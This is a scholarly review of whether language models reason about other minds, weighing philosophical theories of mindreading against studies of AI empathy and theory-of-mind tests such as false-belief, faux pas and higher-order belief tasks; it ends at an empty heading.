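Theory theorists and simulation theorists both treat Ruth as an observer who has to work out what is happening in a hidden mind. Gallagher disagrees. In his interaction theory, Ruth sees the disappointment in the way Nadia puts down her fork and looks at her plate. She catches Nadia's eye and asks Tom for the salad, and what she does next depends on how Nadia responds. Her understanding consists largely in this exchange. Gallagher thinks people turn to theory or simulation only in rare, puzzling cases, such as when a supermarket cashier starts dancing on the counter.

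De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, take this further. As enactivists, they see cognition as something living beings do in dealing with their surroundings, and they argue that an interaction can continue in a way that no participant intends. At the dinner table, the four friends may all keep the awkwardness going although none of them wants it. On this view, understanding arises between people and isn't only something each person achieves separately.

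The best support for interaction theory comes from infants. They respond to faces soon after birth and follow other people's gaze at nine months. At eighteen months, a child who sees an adult struggling with a toy will show the adult how to work it. Gallagher argues that infants do this without theory or simulation. The abilities he describes resemble embodied mentalizing, although he prefers not to call them mentalizing.

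Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, reply that the interactionists' claims are either implausible or compatible with the older theories. It is implausible that people have to interact with someone to understand them, because most five-year-olds pass false-belief tests as onlookers, and adults can follow the feelings of characters in a film. It is much more plausible that people sometimes just see that someone is sad, but unconscious theorising or simulation could make this possible. Theory theorists and simulation theorists already agree that children learn about minds by interacting with people.

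Overgaard and Michael also doubt that people can perceive others' complicated beliefs. Ruth may see that Nadia is upset, but she can hardly see that Nadia thought the job was still open. People also think about other minds when nothing has gone wrong. On a first date, they constantly wonder what the other person is thinking, even if the evening is going well.

One experiment shows how hard it is to tell what an interaction contributes. Two blindfolded people each moved a sensor along the same virtual line. They felt a tap on the finger when they met the other person's sensor, a decoy that copied its movements, or a stationary object. They had to click when they thought they had found the other person, and most clicks were correct. De Jaegher and her colleagues attributed this to the interaction, because participants were just as likely to click when they met the decoy as when they met each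 other, but they met each other more often. Overgaard and Michael reply that the interaction only gave people more chances to be right. Each judgment could have come from a simple rule, such as "if it moves, it's the other person".

Similarly, a user who corrects a chatbot's bad guesses and elaborates on its good ones can make its replies look perceptive, so the transcript is evidence about the user and the chatbot together. A written story with a fixed question avoids this problem, but it also removes the interaction that Gallagher thinks matters most.

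Interaction theory still allows for descriptive mentalizing. *Putting Down the Revolt*, an unpublished manuscript on enactivism, summarises the interactionist explanation that older children pass false-belief tests because they have had more time to learn the social and linguistic norms for giving reasons for people's actions. If so, a model that passes written false-belief tests has probably learned those norms too, and its success would be poor evidence that it could do what Ruth does at the table.

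### Learning about minds from stories and from other people

Language plays a larger part in the philosopher Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis. It holds that Ruth can make sense of Nadia's silence because she grew up with stories about people who hoped for something, saw someone else get it and tried to hide how they felt. Her parents talked with her about what the characters knew and wanted, and she learned how such attitudes fit together. Hutto thinks children acquire a practical skill this way, not a stored theory.

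Cultural differences give this idea some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, European and American mothers reading a picture book are more likely to say that a bear is sad, while Chinese mothers more often mention the tears on its face. Children in several Western countries usually learn that people can hold different beliefs before they learn that someone can be ignorant of a fact. Chinese and Iranian children tend to learn these in the opposite order. But families in these countries differ in many ways besides the stories they tell, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of narrative.

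Overgaard and Michael argue that Hutto's view is in danger of turning into theory theory. Real situations always differ in detail from the stories a child has heard, so a child who had only memorised the stories would not know how to apply them. Children must therefore extract general principles from the stories. The argument applies with less force to language models. A model is trained on far more stories than any child hears, so a situation that would be new to a child may closely resemble something in the model's training text.

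The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith compare mindreading to reading print. Humans did not evolve a mechanism for reading, but people who learn it from others develop specialised brain systems for it. Heyes and Frith propose that people also acquire mindreading through culture. If they are right, Ruth can interpret Nadia partly because other people taught her to talk and think about minds.

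The main difficulty for their proposal is a set of experiments in which infants as young as thirteen months seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs. Heyes thinks that simpler processes, such as shifts of attention, could explain these results. A study by Schuwerk and colleagues (2025), described in the encyclopedia entry, gives her view some support. The researchers tracked where 703 adults and 521 toddlers looked as they waited for a character to act. Where the adults looked depended on whether the character knew something, while the toddlers anticipated actions only from the character's goals. Because the study tested knowledge and ignorance rather than false belief, it doesn't directly overturn the earlier findings.

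If either proposal is right, people learn about minds partly through language, as well as using it to express what they understand. A model's training text then contains much of the material from which children learn. But in Hutto's account, children also talk with adults, and their skill builds on earlier, nonverbal dealings with people. Similarly, children who learn to read can usually already speak. Neither proposal implies that text alone would be enough, and experiments on exposure to language are a better guide to how much people can learn from it.

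The encyclopedia entry describes language models' folk-psychological ability (their skill in explaining people's behaviour by beliefs and desires) as limited and superficial, because they sometimes match people on tests but do worse when the stories become more complex or the format changes. In a 2024 study it cites as an example, GPT-4 did about as well as people on irony but worse at recognising a faux pas. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so its mistakes are weak evidence about them.

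The entry also notes that language models have no innate module for theory of mind and attributes their performance to regularities in the way people write about minds. It leaves open whether that performance amounts to real competence. The lack of an innate module counts against a model only if people's competence is innate, which Gopnik, Hutto, and Heyes and Frith dispute in different ways. A system that learns from regularities in text could still learn general principles, just as children, on Gopnik's account, arrive at a theory partly by listening to other people.

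### Settling on one explanation

None of these theories fully explains how Ruth arrives at disappointment rather than something else. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) make this complaint about the whole field in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, writing that after forty years of research "we still do not know how people ascribe any specific mental state".

They think false-belief tasks hide the problem. Maxi could reasonably expect to find his chocolate in the new place if he knows his mother prefers to keep food there. People agree that he will look in the old cupboard because they share assumptions about what the story leaves out. There are far more possibilities at dinner. Nadia may be disappointed, but she may also be hurt that Tom didn't tell her privately, or be trying to think of something gracious to say. Ruth can have good concepts of belief and desire without knowing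 which explanation to choose.

Apperly and colleagues give two reasons why more careful observation wouldn't solve this. No limited set of observations can rule out every alternative belief, and people are not fully rational, so a mindreader has to decide which of their actions to treat as mistakes. They conclude that successful mindreading must involve more than identifying mental states accurately. In their account, Ruth thinks of a few possible explanations and selects one that other people, including Nadia, would recognise as plausible and appropriate. Past interactions have shaped which explanations come to mind and taught her how to choose among them, so she can now do this alone. Apperly and colleagues compare this to learning what counts as funny or rude in a particular group.

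This makes it harder to dismiss a model for not understanding Nadia the way people do, because nobody can yet say in detail how people do it. It is equally hard to show that a model works the way a person does. But if success depends partly on sharing other people's sense of what is plausible, novels, letters and advice columns give models a great deal to learn from, because they are full of explanations that people found convincing.

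A model could therefore become very good at writing explanations that readers accept. But readers could all agree that Nadia is jealous, and she could truthfully tell them that she was wondering how to congratulate Tom. Apperly and colleagues count the person whose mind is in question among the judges, while a test that relies only on readers' approval excludes that person.

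## The view that model text has only the form of mentalizing

Some clinicians think a language model can convince readers that it mentalizes but can't actually do it. In their view, a person mentalizes with a body, with feelings and usually in a relationship, and reflective language comes from this. The language follows regular patterns, so a model can learn to write it without a body, feelings or a relationship. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) defend this view from the theory of psychotherapy in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, and Epifani and colleagues defend it with an experiment.

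The argument has force because psychologists who use transcripts as evidence of mentalizing rely on the speaker being a person. People seldom explain one another's behaviour at length, with fitting details, unless they can reason about minds. A language model might do so without that ability, because it has learned from an enormous number of such explanations. If that learning can explain the model's text without any reasoning about minds, the text is evidence about the people who wrote the training data, not about the model.

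### What five psychiatrists thought of a model's profiles

Epifani and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model first wrote 20 short stories, and psychiatrists checked that they were plausible. It then played a therapist and questioned volunteers about the stories in Italian. Fifteen people took part in 50 dialogues, most of which had nine to eleven questions and answers. After each dialogue, the model wrote a profile of how the volunteer mentalized, covering the four axes of mentalization-based treatment, how the person regulated feelings, and an overall synthesis. The psychiatrists were therefore judging the model's description of how someone else thinks about minds, which it based on about ten answers.

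Five psychiatrists certified in the treatment, including three who co-wrote the study, read every dialogue and its profile. On each of the six dimensions, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the profile matched their own clinical reading of the dialogue and, separately, how coherent and well grounded its arguments were. The table shows the results for the first rating.

| Dimension of the profile | Average match with the psychiatrists' reading | Reliability of the five psychiatrists' average |
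|---|---|---|
| Implicit–explicit | 3.98 | 0.69 |
| Overall synthesis | 3.98 | 0.64 |
| Self–other | 3.92 | 0.60 |
| Regulation of feelings | 3.88 | 0.78 |
| Cognitive–affective | 3.83 | 0.65 |
| Internal–external | 3.63 | 0.84 |

About 57 per cent of these ratings were 4s and 17 per cent were 5s, while only 4 per cent were 1s or 2s. The ratings for argument had nearly the same distribution. (Epifani and colleagues mention a total of 2,500 ratings in their text, but the design implies 3,000, and the percentages in their table fit that number.)

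The reliability figures measure how consistently the average rating of five psychiatrists separated better profiles from worse ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single psychiatrist's ratings were much less reliable, between about 0.23 and 0.51 by the standard conversion, partly because most profiles got similar scores, which left little difference for the raters to agree about.

The psychiatrists' ratings of how well a profile matched their own reading were also highly correlated with their ratings of its arguments, at 0.83 to 0.97 across the six dimensions. A profile that argued well for a wrong interpretation should have scored high for its arguments and low for its match, so either the model rarely wrote such profiles or the psychiatrists rarely rated them that way.

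### Feelings and circumstances side by side

The model did worst on the internal–external axis. The psychiatrists commented that the profiles described a person's inner states and outer circumstances without explaining how one affected the other.

An invented example shows what they meant. Suppose a volunteer says that she stopped answering her brother's calls after he failed to repay a loan. A profile might read, "She feels resentment and guilt. Her relationship with her brother is under financial strain." Both sentences are true, but they leave out how the feelings arise. A better profile would explain that she resents the unpaid loan, feels guilty when he rings to chat as if nothing had happened, and ignores his calls to avoid both feelings.

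Epifani and colleagues think the model struggled here because it has no experience of its own, and they argue that placing a feeling in a situation requires having been in situations and felt things. This is possible, but their results give it little support. The average score on this axis was only 0.2 points below the next lowest, and the median rating was still 4. Scores also varied about twice as much between dialogues on this axis as on any other, and the psychiatrists agreed best about them, so the model evidently made the connection well in some profiles and badly in others. Since the model had no body in any of the 50 dialogues, the variation is better explained by something that differed between them, such as how much the volunteers said about their circumstances.

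The instructions may also have contributed. The model had to organise each profile by axis, which encourages a writer to describe feelings under one heading and events under another.

### What the ratings support

Epifani and colleagues checked whether the profiles scored highly because, like horoscopes, they seem to fit everyone. They paired some of the dialogues with profiles from other dialogues, and the psychiatrists rated these pairs between 1 and 2 on every dimension. The psychiatrists were therefore responding to how well a profile fitted a particular dialogue, and fluent psychological language alone was not enough for a high score.

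This result counts against the simplest version of the view that the model produces only the form of mentalizing. Unlike a printed sympathy letter, which reads the same whoever receives it, these profiles depended on what a particular person had said.

However, the comparison was easy. With 20 stories in use, a profile from another dialogue would usually have been about a different story, so the psychiatrists could have spotted the mismatch from the events alone. An accurate summary of the dialogue would have passed the same check. Swapping the profiles of two volunteers who had discussed the same story would have been more informative. If the psychiatrists had still rejected the swapped profiles, that would have shown that the model had captured something about how each volunteer thought.

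The study also had no profiles written by people. An experienced psychiatrist's profiles might have averaged 4.8 or 3.6, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model matched human mentalizing or fell short of it. Only psychiatrists rated the profiles, not the volunteers whose minds the profiles described.

The claim that feeling was missing rests on still weaker evidence. In their comments, psychiatrists described the profiles as emotionally neutral, orderly and predictable, and less nuanced than human mentalizing typically is. Epifani and colleagues say they did not analyse these comments systematically and that readers should treat them as informal impressions. Clinical profiles are also meant to be fairly neutral, so a psychiatrist's notes on a patient might well have drawn the same remarks. The model's settings could also have made the text more predictable. In an earlier preprint,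 *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought*, Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2025) reported using a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model favour its most probable next words. In the journal article, they say the settings differed between the stories, dialogues and profiles.

The psychiatrists' expectations may also have mattered. According to the preprint, they did not know that an AI system was involved, which is hard to reconcile with three of them being authors. In the article, Epifani and colleagues say only that nobody told the raters where the profiles came from, and acknowledge that the style could have revealed the source.

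They changed their conclusion in a similar way. In the preprint, they wrote that the model reproduces the structure of reflective thought "but not the psychological dynamics that generate it", and that people mentalize because they experience and the model "because it calculates". In the article, they write that the model reproduces features of reflective language "without providing evidence of the full range of psychological dynamics" found in people. They went from claiming that the process is absent to claiming only that the study did not find it. The design can't support a stronger claim, because psychiatrists who read a finished profile can't tell whether the model reached it by representing the volunteer's beliefs or by some other means.

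The revision is incomplete because the article still attributes the flat emotional tone to "the absence of phenomenological experience", which nobody measured. The article defines algorithmic reflectivity without making any claim about inner states, which is more careful than some of its conclusions. A model could show algorithmic reflectivity and also reason about minds.

### Trust, effort and being understood in return

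Yirmiya and Fonagy accept much of what defenders of language models say. They cite research in which AI systems matched or beat people on theory-of-mind tests, and they think models can simulate cognitive empathy, which is recognising and understanding what someone feels. But they think models lack affective empathy, which is feeling something of what the other person feels, and motivational empathy, which is caring enough to make an effort.

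Epifani and colleagues say that models offer pseudoempathy, by which they mean a user's impression of being understood. They distinguish it from algorithmic reflectivity, which concerns how a text is organised. A dry case report can be highly reflective but comfort no one, and "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" may comfort someone even though it isn't reflective at all.

Yirmiya and Fonagy mainly ask whether a chatbot could do what a therapist does. In their theory, therapy works largely through epistemic trust, a person's willingness to learn from someone who seems authentic and reliable. Suppose a man grew up with parents who mocked him and now takes his manager's silences as contempt. If his therapist told him in the first session that the manager may just be busy, he would probably dismiss the idea. If he comes to feel that the therapist understands what those silences are like for him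 and wants things to go well for him, he may take it seriously. He can then try it out at work and, if it holds up, begin to read other people differently. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite preliminary analyses of therapy sessions to support this account.

Yirmiya and Fonagy doubt that a chatbot can earn this kind of trust. They argue that a therapist's attention shows commitment because her time and energy are limited. The client also learns to mentalize by wondering what she is thinking, and he can feel that the two of them are working something out together, which Yirmiya and Fonagy call the "We-mode". When she misunderstands him, she can admit it and put it right, which often strengthens his trust. In their view, a chatbot's misreading is just a technical error, because no mind has failed to understand another.

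A system's lack of reciprocity and commitment may be a good reason to prefer a human therapist, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the system can reason about minds. A historian can work out from a dead queen's letters what she believed about her advisers, although the queen can't think about the historian in return. A swindler may understand his victim very well without any commitment to her. If mentalizing required reciprocity and commitment, neither the historian nor the swindler would be doing it.

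Yirmiya and Fonagy also write that authentic mentalizing takes deliberate effort, unlike the rapid, automatic processing of AI. But Fonagy's own four axes of mentalizing include implicit mentalizing, which is also rapid and automatic. So effort can't be what makes a process mentalizing, though it may show that someone cares.

Yirmiya and Fonagy define embodied mentalizing as inferring mental states from bodily signals, and by that definition a system without a body might be capable of it. They concede that a system with suitable sensors could detect muscle tension, changes in the voice and even changes in blood flow in the face, and might eventually notice and respond to some bodily changes better than a human therapist does. It could then say, "I notice you seem tense." Such a system would still not meet Shai and Belsky's definition, which also requires adjusting one's own movements. Yirmiya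 and Fonagy also insist that matching a client's signals is different from genuine synchrony between two people, which involves falling out of step and repairing the mismatch.

Their concession undermines the simplest argument from embodiment, that a model can't understand people because it can't perceive their bodies. A camera would solve that problem. The remaining argument has to be that a system needs feelings of its own to understand someone else's. Embodied simulation theorists hold something like this, but what blind people know about sight counts against the general idea that people can understand only what they have experienced.

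Yirmiya and Fonagy also allow that simulated empathy might help people. A client who imagines that a chatbot has a mind might exercise the same abilities she would use with a person, though they leave open whether this would lead to real psychological growth. They worry more about people who have experienced trauma. These people may swing between deep mistrust and excessive belief, and a chatbot's constant agreement could reinforce their harmful ideas.

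### A form that readers like

Readers usually prefer comforting messages from AI systems to those from people. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, combined 19 effects from research comparing the two. All 19 favoured the AI text, by about half a standard deviation on average.

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what readers were responding to. They identified ten tactics that people use in supportive messages, such as paraphrasing what someone said, validating a feeling or offering advice, and marked where each occurred in thousands of replies to Reddit posts. The models' replies tended to follow the same sequence. They began with paraphrase and validation, sometimes added sympathy or encouragement, and then gave advice, information or more paraphrase. For example, a reply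 might read, "You felt left out when they went without you. Anyone would be hurt by that. You could tell one of them how you felt."

In the first of two studies, this opening pattern fitted 88 to 92 per cent of the replies from three models, but only 61 per cent of those from human writers with a background in psychology. A longer version of the pattern fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies, and it accounted for most of the text in the replies it fitted.

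This is the best evidence that models have learned a form. People like the form, and a model can apply it to almost any problem. In the first study, the three models also asked questions in only 1 to 11 per cent of their replies, although someone trying to understand a stranger's trouble often needs to know more. Epifani and colleagues point out that good mentalizing includes recognising the limits of what one knows. But the models had only one reply each and a limit of 150 words, which gave them little reason to ask.

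A template for tactics leaves most of the content open. A reply that follows the template includes a paraphrase, but the model has to decide what in this particular post is worth paraphrasing and which feeling to validate. A trained counsellor may also follow a routine while paying close attention to the client. The template explains why the replies resemble one another, but not how a model fills it in correctly, when it does.

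In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton explains a model's empathy by comparing it to the average of a crowd's guesses about a cow's weight, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. He argues that models learn from millions of people's attempts to comfort one another, and that their replies are "a synthesis of human empathy" without the clumsiness of any one attempt.

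This could well explain why the replies sound kind and tactful, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how they come to fit the user's situation. Everyone in the crowd was looking at the same cow, whereas nobody in the training data was responding to this user's quarrel with her sister. To draw on what people have written about other quarrels, a model has to pick out the ones that resemble this one in relevant ways, which may include what the sisters believe and want. Thornton's comparison doesn't explain how the model does this.

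### The same words with a different author

Readers' judgments of a text depend partly on who they believe wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had AI systems write every reply but told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. When they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI, their ratings fell. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

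Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tested separately how a reply's actual author and its labeled author affected ratings of its empathy. They took 65 questions that patients had posted online, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one reply, with a true or false label of who wrote it, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

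| Actual author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's authorship raised the average by about a point, and the "chatbot" label lowered it by about 0.3. The first difference partly reflects the conditions under which the physicians wrote. They were answering strangers on a public forum, and independent coders found their replies much more hurried. The second difference is less certain because Ruben and colleagues excluded about a thousand people who failed checks, including one on whether they remembered the label, and ended up with twice as many participants in the "physician" groups as in the "chatbot" groups. If the people who forgot the "chatbot" label differed from the rest, excluding them could have distorted the result.

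The size of the penalty varies between experiments. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which the penalty cancelled out the AI text's advantage, so people felt equally heard by correctly labelled replies from either source. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found no significant effect of the label in their first experiment, in which 641 participants rated relationship advice. Almost a third of the people they originally recruited had failed to recall their instructions, so in a second experiment, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page. The AI label then lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality and emotional empathy. Ratings of cognitive and motivational empathy also fell, but not by enough to meet the strict threshold they had set.

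People also care about the source when they can choose it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants decide before each reply whether it would come from a person or an AI system, and always told them the truth about the source. Participants preferred to hear from people, but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them.

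*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers one explanation, that human empathy carries information about the future. A friend who spends an hour on the phone after a funeral will probably help again, but a chatbot's reply, however well written, isn't evidence of future help. This fits Yirmiya and Fonagy's emphasis on commitment and makes the penalty look reasonable. But the penalty is for what the author is likely to feel and do. Changing the label doesn't change the text, so it can't make the text a better or worse account of what someone thinks.

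For the same reason, the high ratings that models get from unsuspecting readers are poor evidence that the models understand anyone. Among these researchers, Festor and colleagues came closest to asking about understanding. They measured cognitive empathy with the statement "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". In their second experiment, participants gave GPT-4's advice an average of 4.17 out of 5 on this statement and people's advice 3.50. But both GPT-4 and the people had written to an imaginary friend, and they knew only a few facts, such as how long the friend's relationship had lasted and whether the trouble was cheating or a move abroad. The friend had no feelings to detect, so the ratings could not show which author was right.

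## The view that sound reasoning in text is evidence of reasoning about minds

Researchers who think that models' text can be evidence of reasoning about minds rely mainly on tests with correct answers, such as Maxi's story.

Proponents of this view argue from how we judge people. Suppose a student reads twenty unfamiliar stories and works out what the characters believe, want and feel. Her teacher concludes that she can reason about minds, without asking how her brain did it. If this ability consists in drawing correct conclusions about mental states from a description, then a model's answers are the same kind of evidence when they are as reliable as the student's.

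### Judging a mind by what it does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this way of thinking its best-known defence. People usually predict one another by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone running towards a bus stop. An onlooker who assumes that the runner wants to catch the bus can predict that the runner will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about the runner's muscles or neurons. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and they best explain it, whatever is going on inside the system.

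Van Dijk and colleagues take a similar but more cautious view. They complain that critics often deny that models "really" understand but seldom explain what real understanding is. We can't observe understanding directly in other people either, but we attribute it to them because doing so helps us deal with them. A chatbot's user may have the same reason. If she says the chatbot thinks she means the Amazon river rather than the company, she knows how to rephrase her question. Van Dijk and colleagues don't claim that models have thoughts, and they accept that scientists may want more from such a description than everyday usefulness, for example a good fit with other theories of the mind.

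Everyday usefulness is a weak standard for attributing beliefs, since a driver can usefully say that his satnav thinks he is on the motorway when he is on the road beside it. Treating a chatbot as having beliefs is also different from showing that it works out what other people believe. Still, the pragmatic view provides a sensible test for the second claim too. If "the model keeps track of what Maxi has seen" predicts its answers to new stories better than any simpler description, there is good reason to accept it.

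The philosopher John Searle thought that behaviour alone could never show understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering Chinese messages. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, although the man understands none of them. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese but thinks the comparison misleads people about neural networks. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose occupant does exactly what the neuron did. None of the occupants understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole replica would. If he is right, being made of simple parts that follow rules doesn't by itself rule out understanding in a model. That doesn't show that any existing model understands, and Kosinski leaves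 readers to decide where understanding begins between a single neuron and a full replica.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask for more than Dennett does, namely internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They assess language models against several philosophical theories of representation, which require, for example, that a system's internal states carry information about the world and affect what it does. They conclude that models meet the main conditions. One piece of evidence is a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers could work out the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

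Goldstein and Levinstein think the question about action is still open. On most theories, beliefs and desires together dispose someone to act, so a person who wants a coffee and believes the café is open is disposed to go there. Agents that write software seem to behave like this, since they break a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and according to Goldstein and Levinstein, each session starts without memory of earlier ones. Small changes in wording can also produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious problem. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation.

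This uncertainty matters more for whether a model has a mind than for whether it can reason about one. A system could work out where Maxi thinks his chocolate is without wanting anything. The three minimal conditions for mindreading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concern how a mindreader represents other people's attitudes, and none requires the mindreader to have goals. Internal representations are therefore the more relevant of Goldstein and Levinstein's two requirements, although a representation of an Othello board is very different from one of someone's mistaken belief.

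### Forty stories and their controls

Kosinski tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks. Half were like Maxi's story, in which an object is moved while someone is away. The other half involved a mislabelled container. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and doesn't look inside. GPT-4 had to complete a sentence in which Sam calls a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something. It wrote "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts. In a version where Sam looked inside first, it wrote "popcorn" 88.5 per cent of the time.

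Each task had several versions, because a system could answer the standard story correctly just by assuming that the character is always mistaken. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. The table compares the correct answers with the answers that three simple rules would give.

| What happens | Where John will look | Rule: where the cat is | Rule: where John put it | Rule: where John last saw it |
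|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket |
| John is in the room when Mark moves it | Box | Box | Basket | Box |
| John is away, but Mark phones to tell him | Box | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Mark takes the cat out and puts it back | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |

Every rule fails at least one version. A system could still pass all four by answering based on whatever John most recently saw or heard. But it would then have to record the information that reached John separately from the facts, which is already much of what it means to track his belief.

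Kosinski also swapped the basket and the box in all four versions and asked both where the cat was and where John would look. A model solved the task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. Someone guessing between the two places would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 tries.

GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of the tasks about containers and 60 per cent of those about moved objects, or 75 per cent overall. GPT-3.5 and the best version of GPT-3 each solved 20 per cent, and the smallest models solved none. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score to that of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough because the children's average comes from earlier studies, most of which used more lenient scoring.

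The control stories greatly lowered the weaker models' scores. Without them, the best version of GPT-3 would have solved 60 per cent of the tasks instead of 20, so many of its correct answers probably came from a shortcut. The control stories lowered GPT-4's score much less.

Memory of published tests also probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4's success, because a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study. Kosinski accepts that the models had been trained on similar ones, but argues that they would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered answer to all eight versions. In his view, the ability could arise from exposure to such stories. He thinks recall and unknown patterns of wording probably explain some of the correct answers, and tracking beliefs may explain others.

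### Hints, irony and tactless remarks

False belief is only a small part of what people understand about one another, so Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The tests covered false beliefs, hints (such as a friend beside a closed window remarking that it's hot), irony, faux pas, and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. They gave each test to about 50 adults and, in 15 separate sessions, to each of three models. People and models read the same written questions.

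The people and all three models made almost no mistakes on the false-belief test. GPT-4 did better than the people on hints, irony and strange stories. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for the tests that were already public, and GPT-4 did no worse on these, so its scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers.

GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The scoring guide requires the answer "no", but GPT-4 usually replied that there wasn't enough information to be sure, which is literally true. People answer "no" because they assume a friend wouldn't deliberately insult someone's new curtains. Apperly and colleagues argue that even Maxi's story depends on shared assumptions of this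 kind.

Strachan and colleagues then asked which was more likely, that the speaker knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now answered every question correctly. But a model that always assumed ignorance would have done the same, so they wrote six new stories, each in three versions, one implying that the speaker didn't know, one implying that she did, and one giving no indication. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence. When the story gave no indication, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 6 when the story implied ignorance and 17 when it implied knowledge.

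LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, had the opposite problem. It scored almost perfectly on the original faux pas test, better than people did. But when the new stories implied that the speaker did know, its answers were not detectably different from its answers when the stories gave no indication of what the speaker knew. Its high score probably came from a tendency to say that the speaker didn't know, while GPT-4's low score came from caution. The original test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

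### Beliefs about beliefs

People also reason about what one person thinks about another's thoughts. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested how many levels of these nested mental states models could follow.

> Priya and her daughter Mia are planning a surprise party for Priya's husband, Dan, on Saturday. While Priya is out, Dan finds an invitation in her coat, reads it and puts it back. Mia watches him from the stairs. At dinner, Dan asks Priya whether she would like to go to the cinema on Saturday. Mia hides a smile.

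The statement "Mia knows that Dan wants Priya to believe that he doesn't know about the party" involves four mental states: what Mia knows, what Dan wants, what Priya believes and what Dan knows. Street and colleagues count the reader's own judgement of whether the statement is true as the first mental state, so the statement is fifth-order.

It is easiest to start at the end of the sentence. Dan does know about the party, because he read the invitation. Priya was out at the time and nobody has told her, so she believes he doesn't know. Dan asked about the cinema even though he knew she had plans that evening, presumably because he wants her to keep believing this. Mia saw him read the invitation and then heard his question, so she can work out what he is doing. The statement is therefore true.

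If Mia had been at school when Dan found the invitation, she would take his question at face value, and the statement would be false, even though nothing about Dan or Priya had changed. She might still smile, because he had come close to spoiling the surprise. To get both versions right, a reader has to track what each of the three people knows, including what they know about one another.

Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words and, for each story, a set of statements from second to sixth order. Half of the statements were true, so LaMDA, an older Google model that answered "true" every time, scored 50 per cent. They also included factual statements of similar complexity, which a reader could judge from memory alone. They didn't publish the stories with the paper so that future models wouldn't learn the answers in training.

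More than 29,000 people in Britain each read one story and judged one statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for the two best models, GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM.

| Order of the statement | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Fourth | 82.1 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Fifth | 98.2 | 82.1 | 76.8 |
| Sixth | 82.1 | 92.9 | 71.4 |

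GPT-4's overall score was not significantly different from people's, while Flan-PaLM's was slightly lower. Street and colleagues scored people by majority vote, counting a statement as correct if most of the roughly 50 people who judged it under the same conditions were right. A majority vote is usually more accurate than most of the voters when they are right more often than wrong, so GPT-4 was held to a higher standard than an average adult's score.

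The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order statements. Street and colleagues used only 14 statements at each order, and each counted four times because they varied the wording of the question and the conditions for reading it. GPT-4 gave six more correct answers out of 56, a gap that two statements could account for, and a direct comparison found no significant difference. Adults did significantly better than GPT-4 at the fifth order, but they also did much better there than at the fourth, which suggests that some statements were harder for reasons unrelated to nesting.

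### Describing feelings

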